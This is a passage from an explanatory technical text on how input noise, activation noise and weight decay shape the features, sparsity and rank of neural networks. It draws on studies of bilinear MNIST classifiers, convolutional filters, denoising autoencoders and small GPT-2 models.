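In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the score was 2x₁x₂ and the eigenvalues were 1 and −1. For the image (1, 1), |Qx|² and the sum of squared eigenvalues are both 2. With σ² = 0.01, the noise adds a variance of 0.08 + 0.0004 = 0.0804, so the score of 2 fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.28.

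Both parts of the variance penalise the use of rarely lit pixels. An entry Qᵢⱼ that links a corner pixel to a central pixel affects the noise-free score only if both are lit, but it contributes to |Qx|² whenever the central pixel is lit, even if the corner pixel is dark. The second part depends on the sum of squared eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the squared entries of Q, so it also penalises links between two pixels that are never lit, on every image, including a blank one.

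### Results on MNIST

Pearce and colleagues' experiments on bilinear classifiers fit this account. Of all the regularisation and augmentation methods they tried, input noise had the largest effect on the features. They trained a series of networks with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise and displayed the top eigenvector of each. As the noise increased, the weight on outlying pixels disappeared and the eigenvectors looked more like digits.

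The noise in these experiments was strong. Pearce and colleagues describe it by a norm, on a scale where an average digit has a norm of about 0.3, and their standard setting was 0.5. They don't define the scale further, but they note that noise with a norm of 1 leaves a digit heavily distorted and still discernible. Bishop's result assumes small noise, so it may not be reliable for these networks, though the variance formula for a quadratic score holds at any noise level.

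Input noise concentrated the leading features on fewer pixels, but weight decay had little effect on the effective pixel count, which Pearce and colleagues measured for the top five eigenvectors. The two methods are equivalent in a linear model with a single set of weights, but the bilinear classifier has several weight matrices. Weight decay shrinks each matrix separately, while input noise penalises the whole network's sensitivity to each pixel. No entry in a weight matrix represents the corner pixel's influence on the score for five, so weight decay can't penalise that influence directly.

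### Why the type of noise matters

Pearce and colleagues compared three types of input noise. Gaussian noise gave the best trade-off between accuracy and feature interpretability. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels fully black or fully white, lowered both. Perlin noise, which varies smoothly across the image to form soft patches, did worst, and the overfitting patterns remained.

The linear penalty wᵀSw offers an explanation for the failure of Perlin noise. Suppose the noise on two neighbouring pixels has variance σ² and a correlation of 0.9. The penalty on their weights is

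σ²(w₁² + w₂² + 1.8w₁w₂)

This can be rewritten in terms of the sum and the difference of the weights, s = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and d = (w₁ − w₂)/√2:

1.9σ²s² + 0.1σ²d²

White noise would penalise equal and opposite weights by the same amount, σ². Correlated noise almost doubles the penalty on equal weights, the kind of pattern needed to detect a broad pen stroke. It removes 90% of the penalty on opposite weights, because it raises or lowers both pixels together and opposite weights cancel most of the change.

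A network could use this to keep detecting specks of ink. A weight of 1 on a corner pixel alone incurs a penalty of σ² under either type of noise. Giving its neighbour a weight of −0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.19σ² under the correlated noise, but raises it to 1.81σ² under white noise. The pair still responds to a speck in the corner if the neighbour is dark. Weights on more neighbours could cancel more of the correlated noise.

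This explanation is derived from the linear model rather than taken from Pearce and colleagues, and it assumes that the three types of noise had comparable strength. It can be tested, because if it is correct, the overfitting patterns that survive Perlin noise should contain adjacent weights of opposite sign.

The linear penalty can't explain why salt-and-pepper noise did worse than Gaussian noise, because it depends only on the noise's variance and correlations. If each pixel has a 2% chance of turning black or white with equal probability, a dark pixel turns white 1% of the time. The variance is then about 0.01, the same as for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. But a bilinear layer also multiplies each pixel by itself. For a dark pixel, the variance of the squared noise is about 0.0099 with salt-and-pepper noise and 0.0002 with Gaussian noise, so rare, large changes disturb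 a quadratic score much more than frequent small ones. This could explain the lower accuracy, but it doesn't obviously explain why the features were less interpretable.

Perlin noise is one alternative to white noise. Jacobsen and colleagues designed another, which follows the shape of the data. They assume that real data lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input. White noise mostly pushes a data point off this surface and produces inputs that would never occur. Their simplest alternative keeps only the part of the noise parallel to the surface at the data point. Two more elaborate versions move the point along the surface, either in a straight path or in many small random steps.

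They tested these methods on six surfaces in three-dimensional space, mostly with 200 training points each. On the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, white noise did not improve on training without noise. Parallel noise reduced the error to 62% of the no-noise level, and the two methods that stay on the surface reduced it to 47% and 46%. On the other five surfaces, the differences were mostly within the margin of error. On one of them, a thin ring, training without noise did best.

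These tests measure accuracy on toy problems, so they don't show that the same noise would produce cleaner image features. In a linear model, noise parallel to the surface penalises only the component of w parallel to it. If a pixel is dark in all the training images, no movement along the surface changes it, so the noise does not penalise its weight. The overfitting patterns near the border of MNIST images probably lie mostly in directions in which the data hardly vary. White noise penalises weights in those directions because it is equally strong in every direction, whatever the shape of the data, which is also why it can be inefficient on a Swiss roll.

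### Noise inside the network

Researchers can also add noise to the activations between layers, but the two papers by Pearce and colleagues seem to disagree about whether this helps. In their June 2024 workshop paper, they added Gaussian noise to the input of every layer, with a standard deviation 0.33 times that of the values it was added to. Validation accuracy rose from 98.05% to 98.34%, and the large weights near the edge of the image disappeared, along with much of the fine graininess. In their October 2024 paper, they report that noise on the activations alone had no measurable effect in any of their experiments, and suggest that their networks may have been too shallow for it to matter.

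The results are compatible, because the workshop paper also added noise to the image. That input noise alone may have produced the whole improvement. The gain in accuracy is also small, at 29 images in 10,000, so establishing it firmly would require repeated training runs.

The difference may also arise because a network can make fixed-size noise on its hidden activations negligible by making the activations larger. Suppose a linear network computes hidden activations W₁x and then an output w₂ · W₁x. Noise of variance σ² on the hidden activations adds σ²|w₂|² to the squared error. If the network multiplies W₁ by 10 and divides w₂ by 10, its output is unchanged but the added error falls to a hundredth of its original value. Rescaling doesn't help with input noise, because the network doesn't control the brightness of the images, or with noise that grows in proportion to the activations, as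 in the workshop paper. Neither paper tests this explanation, and weight decay would limit the rescaling by penalising large weights.

In deeper networks, noise at every layer does not affect all layers equally. Camuto and colleagues showed that it regularises the layers near the output most heavily. Consider a chain of three layers that multiply a single number by a, then b, then c. White noise of variance σ² on the input of each layer adds

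σ²[(abc)² + (bc)² + c²]

to the squared error. The last layer's weight c appears in all three terms, while a appears in only one, since noise added at any point must pass through every later layer. Camuto and colleagues observed the predicted pattern in ReLU networks with six layers of 256 units, which they trained to reproduce a sum of sine waves. With noise, the later layers had smaller effective weights than the earlier ones. Without noise, this ordering was absent.

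Camuto and colleagues also describe the effect as favouring smooth functions with low frequencies. They call a function smooth if its output changes slowly as the input changes, which does not require neighbouring pixels to have similar weights. For a linear model, this smoothness depends only on the size of w. Shuffling the pixels of a template therefore leaves the function exactly as smooth, even if it turns a clean stroke into scattered dots.

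### Low-frequency filters in convolutional networks

In convolutional networks, input noise makes the response to images spatially smoother. A first-layer filter slides across the whole image, so none of its weights applies only to a rarely lit corner. The low-power patterns that noise can remove from the filter are high spatial frequencies, because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, while white noise has the same power at every frequency. If a broad wave has a power of 1 in the images and a fine wave has a power of 0.001, noise with σ² = 0.01 leaves a linear filter with 99% of its response to the broad wave and only 9% of its response to the fine one.

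In an early experiment, Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015) found a change of this kind in trained filters (*Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*). They took networks that could already classify traffic signs or small colour photographs and trained the convolutional layers further on images with Gaussian noise, keeping the fully connected layers fixed so that only the filters could adapt. In the three networks whose filters they examined, the first layer then passed a narrower range of frequencies. One of the photograph classifiers became far more resistant to noise. Of the images it could recognise without noise, it had classified only 30% correctly at the strongest noise level, but after the further training it classified 85% correctly. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 79.8% to 78.2%.

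*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured the dependence on frequency more directly. The researchers added a single wave of fixed strength to test images and recorded the error rate for each frequency and orientation. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained with Gaussian noise was much less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

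This shift lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 96.26% to 93.69%. Accuracy on images with shot noise, a grainy type of camera noise, rose from 68% to 92%, but accuracy on images with artificial fog, which changes mainly the low frequencies, fell from 90% to 72%. High frequencies carry useful information about photographs. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on images that contained only high frequencies, and it reached more than 50% accuracy using details that people can barely see.

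In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues displayed the first-layer filters of several networks. The filters of the network trained with Gaussian noise included no high-frequency patterns. To make the effect clear, they used noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, ten times the maximum they otherwise selected. Weaker noise also made the networks' predictions less sensitive to high frequencies, but it may not remove every high-frequency filter.

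Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also avoided most of the drawbacks of adding noise to the whole image by adding it only inside a square patch at a random position in each image. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way reached 96.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94.1% for noise over the whole image and 96.2% for no noise. It kept high-frequency filters in the first layer, yet its predictions were fairly insensitive to high-frequency disturbances.

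The linear theory can't explain this result. Averaged over random patch positions, the noise on different pixels is still uncorrelated, so the penalty is still a sum of squared weights, though its strength varies slightly across the image. So a linear filter would lose its high frequencies much as before. In a deep network, however, later layers can learn to use fine detail from the clean part of an image and ignore it in the noisy patch. The effect of noise on the filters therefore depends partly on whether the rest of the network can handle the noise instead.

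In an experiment similar to the Perlin comparison, Yin and colleagues also trained a network with random noise that had the same mix of mostly low frequencies as fog. This made the network more resistant to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images contain much more low-frequency information. In the MNIST experiments, too, the smoothly varying noise interfered more with the broad patterns that a network needs than with the fine ones.

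*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) bears indirectly on these filter measurements, which date from 2015 and 2019. It concerns networks that learn without labels, by giving similar outputs to altered copies of the same image. With a wide range of alterations, these networks learned filters that each responded to a narrow band of frequencies. The networks were more sensitive to higher frequencies, but ignored frequencies with low power in the training images. So other augmentations can also lead a network to neglect low-power patterns, although networks trained with noise instead become less sensitive to high frequencies in general.

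### Why noise makes features both sparser and smoother

Noise makes features sparser in the MNIST results and smoother in the research on convolutional networks. The linear model predicts both effects, because single border pixels and fine spatial patterns both have low power.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels near the centre of an image each have a mean square of 0.25, and their product averages 0.2 because they are usually lit together. The pattern with equal weights on both pixels has a power of 0.45, and the pattern with opposite weights has a power of 0.05. The table compares these patterns with the border pixel from the first example.

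| Pattern | Power | Weight kept at σ² = 0.01 | Weight kept at σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on two central neighbours | 0.45 | 98% | 82% |
| Opposite weights on two central neighbours | 0.05 | 83% | 33% |
| Single border pixel | 0.0005 | 5% | 0.5% |

Weak noise removes most of the weight at the border and barely changes the centre. Stronger noise also reduces the differences between the weights of neighbouring pixels in the centre, which makes that area smoother. This matches the workshop paper by Pearce and colleagues, in which noise removed both the large values at the edge and the graininess elsewhere.

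Removing small weights from hundreds of border pixels can lower the effective pixel count considerably, while smoothing tends to raise it by spreading weight over neighbouring pixels. For example, if the best weights for the two central pixels are (1, 0) without noise, adding noise with σ² = 0.1 changes them to about (0.58, 0.24) and raises their effective count from 1 to 1.7. The count fell overall in the MNIST classifiers, so removing stray weights must have lowered it more than any smoothing raised it.

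A small convolutional filter has no empty border from which noise could remove weight, so noise only smooths it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks had smoother but less sparse filters. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training shifts networks towards low frequencies much as Gaussian noise does. The increase in spatial sparsity may therefore be partly due to MNIST's empty margins. One could test this by training bilinear classifiers with noise on photographs that fill the frame. The linear model predicts that their features would become smoother, with a much smaller gain in sparsity or none.

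## How noise makes units fire rarely

In the linear and bilinear models of the previous section, input noise always reaches the output, and training can only weaken its effect by changing the weights. A ReLU unit can also block noise, because it outputs zero whenever its pre-activation, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, is negative. If the pre-activation is far below zero, small random changes leave the output at zero. Training with noise therefore favours units that are off for most inputs, a property called activation sparsity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) analysed this effect mathematically and tested it in several kinds of network.

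### One unit under noise

White noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation |w|σ to a unit's pre-activation, where |w| is the length of its weight vector. The table shows how this noise changes the output of a ReLU unit at three pre-activations when |w|σ = 1.

| Pre-activation without noise | Chance that the unit is on with noise | Average change in output | Mean squared change in output |
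|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.0004 | 1.00 |

Without noise, the units at −3 and 0 both output zero. With noise, the unit at 0 switches on half the time, and its mean squared change is about 2,500 times as large. The unit at 3 almost never switches off, but it passes on nearly all the noise. (These values follow directly from the Gaussian distribution. The formula that Bricken and colleagues printed for inactive units omits a subtraction and gives 0.015 instead of 0.0002 at −3, which doesn't change the order.)

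### Three terms in the loss

Bricken and colleagues started with an autoencoder that receives a noisy image and must reconstruct the clean one. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each output pixel is a weighted sum of their activations. Let r be the error in one output pixel without noise (the target minus the output), and let dⱼ be the weight from hidden unit j to that pixel. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

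r² − 2rΣdⱼmⱼ + Σdⱼ²sⱼ + Σdⱼdₖcⱼₖ

Here mⱼ is the average change in unit j's activation and sⱼ is its mean squared change, as in the table. The last sum runs over pairs of different units, and cⱼₖ is the average product of their changes.

The term with sⱼ favours sparsity because it is close to zero for a unit far below the threshold and largest for an active unit. A unit should therefore be active only when its contribution to the reconstruction outweighs the noise it lets through.

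The term with mⱼ favours a wide margin around the threshold. Noise raises a unit's average output because ReLU cuts off negative values but not positive ones, and this shift is largest at a pre-activation of 0. According to Bricken and colleagues, a unit should therefore jump from far below the threshold to far above it when its pattern appears. This prediction is less secure than the one about sparsity because the term can have either sign, depending on r and dⱼ, so the shift sometimes reduces the error. For an active unit, sⱼ also favours a narrower margin, since it falls from 1.00 to 0.50 as the pre-activation drops from 3 to 0.

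The term with cⱼₖ favours specialised weights. Suppose two active units each contribute to an output with a weight of ½, and each receives noise of variance 1. If they have the same template, they receive the same noise, and the output has a noise variance of 1. If their templates cover different pixels, the noise is independent and the output variance is 0.5. The penalty is also smaller when units with overlapping templates are rarely active together.

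Specialised weights also help a single unit to reject noise. Suppose a pattern sets 25 pixels to 1 and the rest to 0, and each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a unit has weight 1 on those 25 pixels and 0 elsewhere, the pattern adds 25 to its input, and the noise in its input has a standard deviation of 5. A bias of −15 then puts the unit's average input three standard deviations below the threshold when the pattern is absent and two above when it is present. If the unit also has weight 1 on 75 other pixels, the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 10. Keeping the same three-standard-deviation margin now takes a bias of −30, so the pattern alone can no longer switch the unit on. Scaling all the weights doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise as much as the pattern.

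Trained networks partly matched the predictions. In autoencoders trained on images, most pre-activations were negative, with a tail of positive values that grew longer as the noise increased. Networks trained with more noise also had smaller values of cⱼₖ, although this would happen even without specialisation if fewer units were on. Bricken and colleagues could not measure specialisation directly. Filters trained with noise looked far more structured than those trained without it, but the disordered filters trained without noise were more distinct from one another by simple measures such as cosine similarity.

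### Why penalising the slope is not enough

Bishop's small-noise approximation replaces noise with a penalty on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Bricken and colleagues report that training with this penalty alone produced neither sparse activations nor structured filters.

One possible reason is that ReLU's slope is 0 everywhere below the threshold and 1 everywhere above it. The penalty is therefore the same at a pre-activation of −0.01 as at −3, although noise with a standard deviation of 1 switches the first unit on about half the time and the second about once in 740. Slightly lowering a unit's bias also leaves the penalty unchanged unless the unit crosses the threshold for some image, so the penalty gives gradient descent no signal to lower the bias. Real noise provides this signal because it sometimes carries a unit across the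 threshold. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* that small changes to the weights leave ReLU's slope constant, which makes it harder for training to reduce that slope.

This explanation would also reconcile the failed experiment with a derivation in the appendix of the paper by Bricken and colleagues, which concludes that the slope penalty should favour inactive units. The penalty is lower when more units are off, but gradient descent may be unable to reach that state. One could test the explanation with GELU, a relative of ReLU whose slope changes gradually. If it is right, the slope penalty alone should be able to lower the biases in a GELU network.

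As described in the previous section, Camuto and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind reproduced most of the effect of noise on test error. Two training methods can therefore affect error similarly but leave very different numbers of units active.

### Edge detectors from noisy photographs

In the main experiment, an autoencoder with 10,000 hidden units reconstructed the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Some versions used the raw pixels, and others used embeddings of 256 numbers per image, computed by a pretrained network. In the embedding version, the share of active units fell steadily as the noise increased, but every unit still responded to some images. The biases converged to nearly the same negative value and the weight vectors to nearly the same length, so almost the same number of units was active for every image. Replacing the 10,000 biases with one shared bias gave almost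 the same sparsity and error.

The result held for layers of 100 to 100,000 units, for MNIST and three other image datasets, and for non-Gaussian noise. Salt-and-pepper noise also made units fire less often, but Pearce and colleagues found that it made the features of their MNIST classifiers harder to interpret, so sparse activation doesn't guarantee interpretable features.

When the autoencoder worked on raw pixels, noise also changed the filters. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.1, and most clearly between 0.3 and 1.5, many units developed one of two patterns also found in animal visual systems. Gabor filters have a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the sides, and detect edges at a particular position and angle. Centre-surround filters have a spot of one sign inside a ring of the opposite sign. Both cover only part of the image, so noise made these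 features spatially sparse as well as rarely active. Bricken and colleagues judged the filters by eye and did not measure their similarity to biological ones.

Earlier researchers had found parts of this result. As Bricken and colleagues recount, Vincent and colleagues showed in 2008 that denoising autoencoders trained on MNIST learn filters resembling Gabor filters. But MNIST digits consist of strokes, so these filters could just be stroke detectors. Photographs are a better test of whether noise leads to edge detectors in general. Poole and colleagues reported in 2014 that injecting noise makes activations sparse, and compared noise at different layers with dropout. Bricken and colleagues found an error in the Poole team's equation for the slope penalty, which that team confirmed, and derived a corrected version.

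Karklin and Simoncelli's 2011 model of vision came closest to the result of Bricken and colleagues. It learned response functions similar to ReLU, with negative thresholds, and its filters changed from Gabor to centre-surround as the noise increased. However, it also penalised activity explicitly and had noise inside the model. Bricken and colleagues obtained both kinds of filter with noise on the input alone, which suggests that the explicit penalty is unnecessary. They propose that centre-surround filters are less sensitive to noise because they cover a smaller area. This is doubtful for white noise, because the noise in a unit's weighted sum depends on the length of its weight vector, not the area it covers.

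Other ways of making activations sparse gave different filters. A penalty on the sum of the activations, combined with weight vectors of fixed length, produced Gabor filters but no centre-surround ones. Another method, Top-k, sets all but the k most active units to zero for each image. Some of its units memorised individual training images, including recognisable cars and frogs. These units fire very rarely, so sparse activations do not guarantee general features.

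The three terms may not fully explain the sparsity. On the embeddings, plain gradient descent with large batches or a low learning rate left about half the units active. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the noise cancels out when each update averages over many examples. But the three terms are themselves averages over the noise, so larger batches should estimate them more accurately, not remove them. Random fluctuations between updates may therefore also contribute to sparsity. On raw pixels, however, even batches of all 50,000 images produced sparse activations.

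### Classifiers and a small language model

Noise reduced the share of active units less in classifiers than in autoencoders. In a classifier with one hidden layer, trained on the CIFAR-10 embeddings, 66% of units were active without noise, 55% with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 45% with 0.3. Validation accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3% at both noise levels. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a classifier can tolerate more interference between units because it only has to separate ten groups of images, while an autoencoder has to reproduce every detail.

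These figures come from networks whose training ended without noise. The researchers trained with full noise for 800 passes through the data, then gradually reduced it to zero over the next 800, but the units did not become more active again. One likely reason is that a ReLU unit receives no gradient from an image that doesn't activate it, so training without noise can do little to switch it back on.

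They then trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word or word fragment in Wikipedia articles. Each model had three blocks, and they added noise to the input of each block's MLP layer, which is the ReLU-like layer. They removed the noise after 200,000 of the 1.7 million training steps. The table shows the models at the end of training.

| Standard deviation of early noise | Active units, block 1 | Active units, block 2 | Active units, block 3 | Validation accuracy |
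|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 43.7% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 42.0% |

With noise of standard deviation 3, the middle block used about an eighth as many units as without noise, and accuracy did not drop. Only the strongest noise clearly harmed accuracy. These models had no dead units, so the sparsity came from units that fired on only some inputs.

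### Dead units and other failures

A dead unit is off for every input. Dead units lower the average share of active units without making the others more selective. For example, if 800 of 1,000 units die and each of the other 200 still responds to half the images, only 10% of units are active on average, but the network is effectively a smaller, dense one.

Dead units explain some of the apparent sparsity. In a classifier with three hidden layers, noise on the input reduced activity in the second and third layers, but only because units had died. This was partly due to the optimiser, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that updates each weight using a running average of past gradients, so it can keep changing the weights of a unit that is currently inactive. With plain gradient descent, units died only in the final layer, and the second layer became sparse because its units fired selectively.

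Adam can also kill units in a network with one hidden layer if training continues long enough. In one autoencoder, almost all units were still alive when the error and the share of active units levelled off at around 800 passes through the data, so the original sparsity did not depend on dead units. Much later, 92% of the units were dead, but the error had not increased. Units also die in networks trained without added noise. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) found evidence that training dynamics, rather than random accidents, are the main cause in small language models.

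The clearest failure was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. It was trained first with noise added to the pixels, then for a long period without noise. It classified every training image correctly, but its validation accuracy was about 62%, compared with 82% for a network trained entirely without noise. Many units had died. Changing the optimiser prevented most of these deaths but did not restore the accuracy, so the dead units did not cause the drop in accuracy.

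Bricken and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers are incompatible with noisy training. The experiments in the previous section are evidence against this as a general rule. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues' convolutional network lost only about two percentage points on the same dataset when they added noise to whole images. Their noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.1, while the weakest noise in the AlexNet experiments was 0.5. The strength of the noise may therefore matter more than convolution, though the two studies may have scaled their pixels differently.

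Whether units become sparse also depends on the shape of the activation function. Sigmoid units, whose output rises from 0 to 1, and tanh units, whose output rises from −1 to 1, generally did not. Both functions are flat at each end, so a unit can block noise by being strongly on as well as by being off. In the appendix, however, sigmoid units did become somewhat sparser on CIFAR-10 pixels, though less than ReLU units and without forming edge detectors.

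To separate flatness from inactivity more directly, Peng and colleagues designed activation functions with a flat stretch where the output is not zero, and used them in an image model trained on CIFAR-10. In most of the deeper MLP layers, at least 70% of the activations ended up on the flat stretch, so most units were active but insensitive to small changes in their input. This supports the idea that training pushes activations towards flat regions, and that ReLU networks become sparse because ReLU is flat where its output is zero. The experiment did not, however, add random noise to the images.

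When Bricken and colleagues added noise only before the second or third layer of a classifier, it had little effect because the weights and biases of the preceding layers became very large, making the activations much larger than the noise. As suggested in the previous section, the same rescaling may help explain why noise on hidden activations did so little for Pearce and colleagues. GPT-2 had less of this problem. Bricken and colleagues suggest that its layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, and the connections that bypass each layer may explain why noise at every block did not harm it.

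### Larger models and sparsity without added noise

No one has closely replicated the GPT-2 experiment in a large language model. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test. It fine-tuned five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters while adding noise to selected layers. Two Llama models and a Qwen model then had more hidden values at or near zero in some layers, but Gemma 3 1B and Mistral 7B showed no clear change.

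This is weak evidence for or against the theory. Khadangi and colleagues trained on only 832 short examples and adjusted only a small set of added weights in the attention layers. They also changed the training objective to favour consistent outputs under different noise, so noise was not the only difference from ordinary fine-tuning. They counted small values in the hidden states that pass between layers, rather than inactive units within the MLP layers.

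Large models can also be sparse without added noise. Peng and colleagues found that about 9% of MLP units were active for a typical input in a standard image model with ReLU units, and about 30% in the language model T5-Base. These results limit the claim by Bricken and colleagues that networks don't typically become sparse on their own. Without noise, their own GPT-2 had fewer than a third of its units active in each block.

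Peng and colleagues attribute this sparsity to training's tendency to settle in flat minima, solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Each training step uses a random sample of the data, and this randomness tends to push the weights out of sharp minima. An inactive ReLU unit contributes to flatness because slightly changing its incoming weights has no effect on the output. Their theory doesn't explain why the quantities it relates change as they do during training. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) instead attributes the sparsity of ReLU networks to a drift in their weights during training. Under either explanation, added noise strengthens a tendency towards sparsity that ordinary training already has.

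This tendency is harder to measure in most modern language models. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), they typically use smooth activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, although many activations are small enough to count as effectively inactive. The number of units counted as active therefore depends on the cut-off researchers choose.

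If noise favours sparse activations, sparse activations should help a network cope with noise. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) tests this idea. The researchers divided the units of T5-Base into 96 groups and used only some of the groups for each input. With 40 groups active, the model classified the sentiment of sentences with swapped words or typing errors more accurately than the full model did. The test covered only one task, and errors in text differ greatly from Gaussian noise on activations.

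### Units that fire rarely can still mix features

Bricken and colleagues hoped that noisy training might reduce the number of polysemantic units, but later experiments gave reason for doubt. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) describes models by Brian Chen, a collaborator at the AI company Anthropic, in which units typically fired alone but were still polysemantic. A unit that fires for one input in a thousand can respond to two unrelated rare patterns.

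Noise may even preserve such mixtures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of simplified models that had enough units to give each feature its own. The random starting weights sometimes led several features to share a unit, and noise or a sparsity penalty could then keep them there. These features might be rare enough that the unit stayed off most of the time, so neither the noise nor the penalty would necessarily separate them.

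## How weight decay reduces the number of features

In a linear model, weight decay and white input noise both penalise the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks useful weights without making them exactly zero. But in the bilinear MNIST classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, weight decay reduced the number of eigenvalues that mattered, while input noise increased it. This is probably because a bilinear network multiplies several weights together, and a squared penalty affects a product very differently from a single weight.

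### Why a squared penalty removes products

Suppose a model fits a positive target s with a single weight w, and the loss is (w − s)²/2 + λw²/2. The loss is lowest at w = s/(1 + λ), which is never zero because the penalty's pull towards zero, λw, weakens as w shrinks.

Now suppose the model uses the product c = ab of two weights, and decay applies to each. Many pairs give the same product at different costs. For c = 4, the pair (4, 1) costs (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, while (2, 2) costs only (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The cheapest pair always has two weights of equal size, √|c|, so

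lowest value of (a² + b²)/2 with ab = c is |c|

The penalty on the product c is therefore λ|c|, which pulls c towards zero with the same strength λ however small c becomes. The best value of c is s − λ if s is larger than λ, and exactly zero otherwise.

The same holds for matrices. If a network uses the product of two matrices, the minimum of half the sum of their squared entries, for a given product, is the product's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) compares the two cases for a linear network and tests the product on a target matrix with singular values from 0.2 to 1. The table lists the values from the paper's formulas for λ = 0.4.

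| Target singular value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by one matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Learned by a product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The single matrix keeps all five patterns at reduced strength. The product drops the two weakest.

This calculation assumes that training finds the cheapest pair of factors. Gradient descent does move towards it. If g is the derivative of the training error with respect to c, the gradient for a is gb and the gradient for b is ga. Over time, a² therefore changes at the rate −2gab − 2λa², and b² at the rate −2gab − 2λb². The first term is the same in both, so it cancels in the difference:

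rate of change of (a² − b²) = −2λ(a² − b²)

The imbalance shrinks exponentially, regardless of the data. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, it falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 5,000 steps. Kobayashi and colleagues proved the matrix version of this result, so weight decay can start to favour low rank long before training converges.

### Products of three or more weights

When three weights multiply to give c, the weight decay penalty is smallest if each has size |c|^(1/3), which gives a penalty of 1.5|c|^(2/3). With L weights, the smallest penalty is (L/2)|c|^(2/L).

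For a product of L matrices, the cost is (L/2)Σσᵢ^(2/L), where the σᵢ are the singular values of the product. The sum is a power of what mathematicians call the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, describe this result and conclude that deeper products shrink their singular values more aggressively. (They print the constant as 2/L, which equals the correct L/2 only for two factors.)

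The number of factors determines whether the penalty is lower for a few strong components or many weak ones. The table compares two ways of reaching a total strength of 8.

| Components | Cost with three factors | Cost with two factors | Sum of squared strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of strength 8 | 6 | 8 | 64 |
| Eight of strength 1 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

With three factors, the weight decay penalty on the single strong component is half the penalty on the eight weak ones. With two factors, the penalties are equal, although weight decay can still remove a component that contributes too little to the fit. A penalty on the sum of squares is much smaller for the eight weak components. Input noise penalises a bilinear network partly through the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so this simple comparison predicts that weight decay leaves few features and input noise leaves many.

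The comparison holds the total strength fixed, which only crudely approximates the requirement to fit the data. In a real network, eight different features can usually do more than a single strong one, and weight decay removes only the features that reduce the data-fitting loss by less than they add to the weight penalty.

### Applying the argument to a bilinear layer

A hidden unit in a bilinear layer has two input vectors, a and b, and output weights u, which pass its result to the ten digit scores. Doubling the length of a and halving that of b leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, so decay tends to equalise the lengths of a, b and u. When they are equal, the penalty on a unit of strength s = |u||a||b| is 1.5s^(2/3). This is the three-factor penalty, so decay should concentrate the computation in few hidden units. This derivation isn't in the two papers by Pearce and colleagues, and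 it omits the embedding, whose weights all the hidden units share.

Removing hidden units also removes eigenvalues, because each unit contributes a matrix with at most two non-zero eigenvalues to each digit. A layer with 20 active units has at most 40 non-zero eigenvalues per digit, even if its weight matrices have 512 rows.

But decay penalises the weights, not the eigenvalues. In the earlier two-pixel example, one hidden unit computed the score 2x₁x₂, which has eigenvalues of 1 and −1. That unit has strength 2 and a penalty of 1.5 × 2^(2/3), or about 2.4. Two hidden units could compute the same score with one eigenvector each, but their total penalty would be 3, even though the function and its eigenvalues are the same. The penalty is also lower when several digits share a unit. If two digits use the same template with strength 1, the penalty is about 1.9 for a shared unit and 3 for two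 separate units, although sharing doesn't reduce the number of eigenvalues for either digit.

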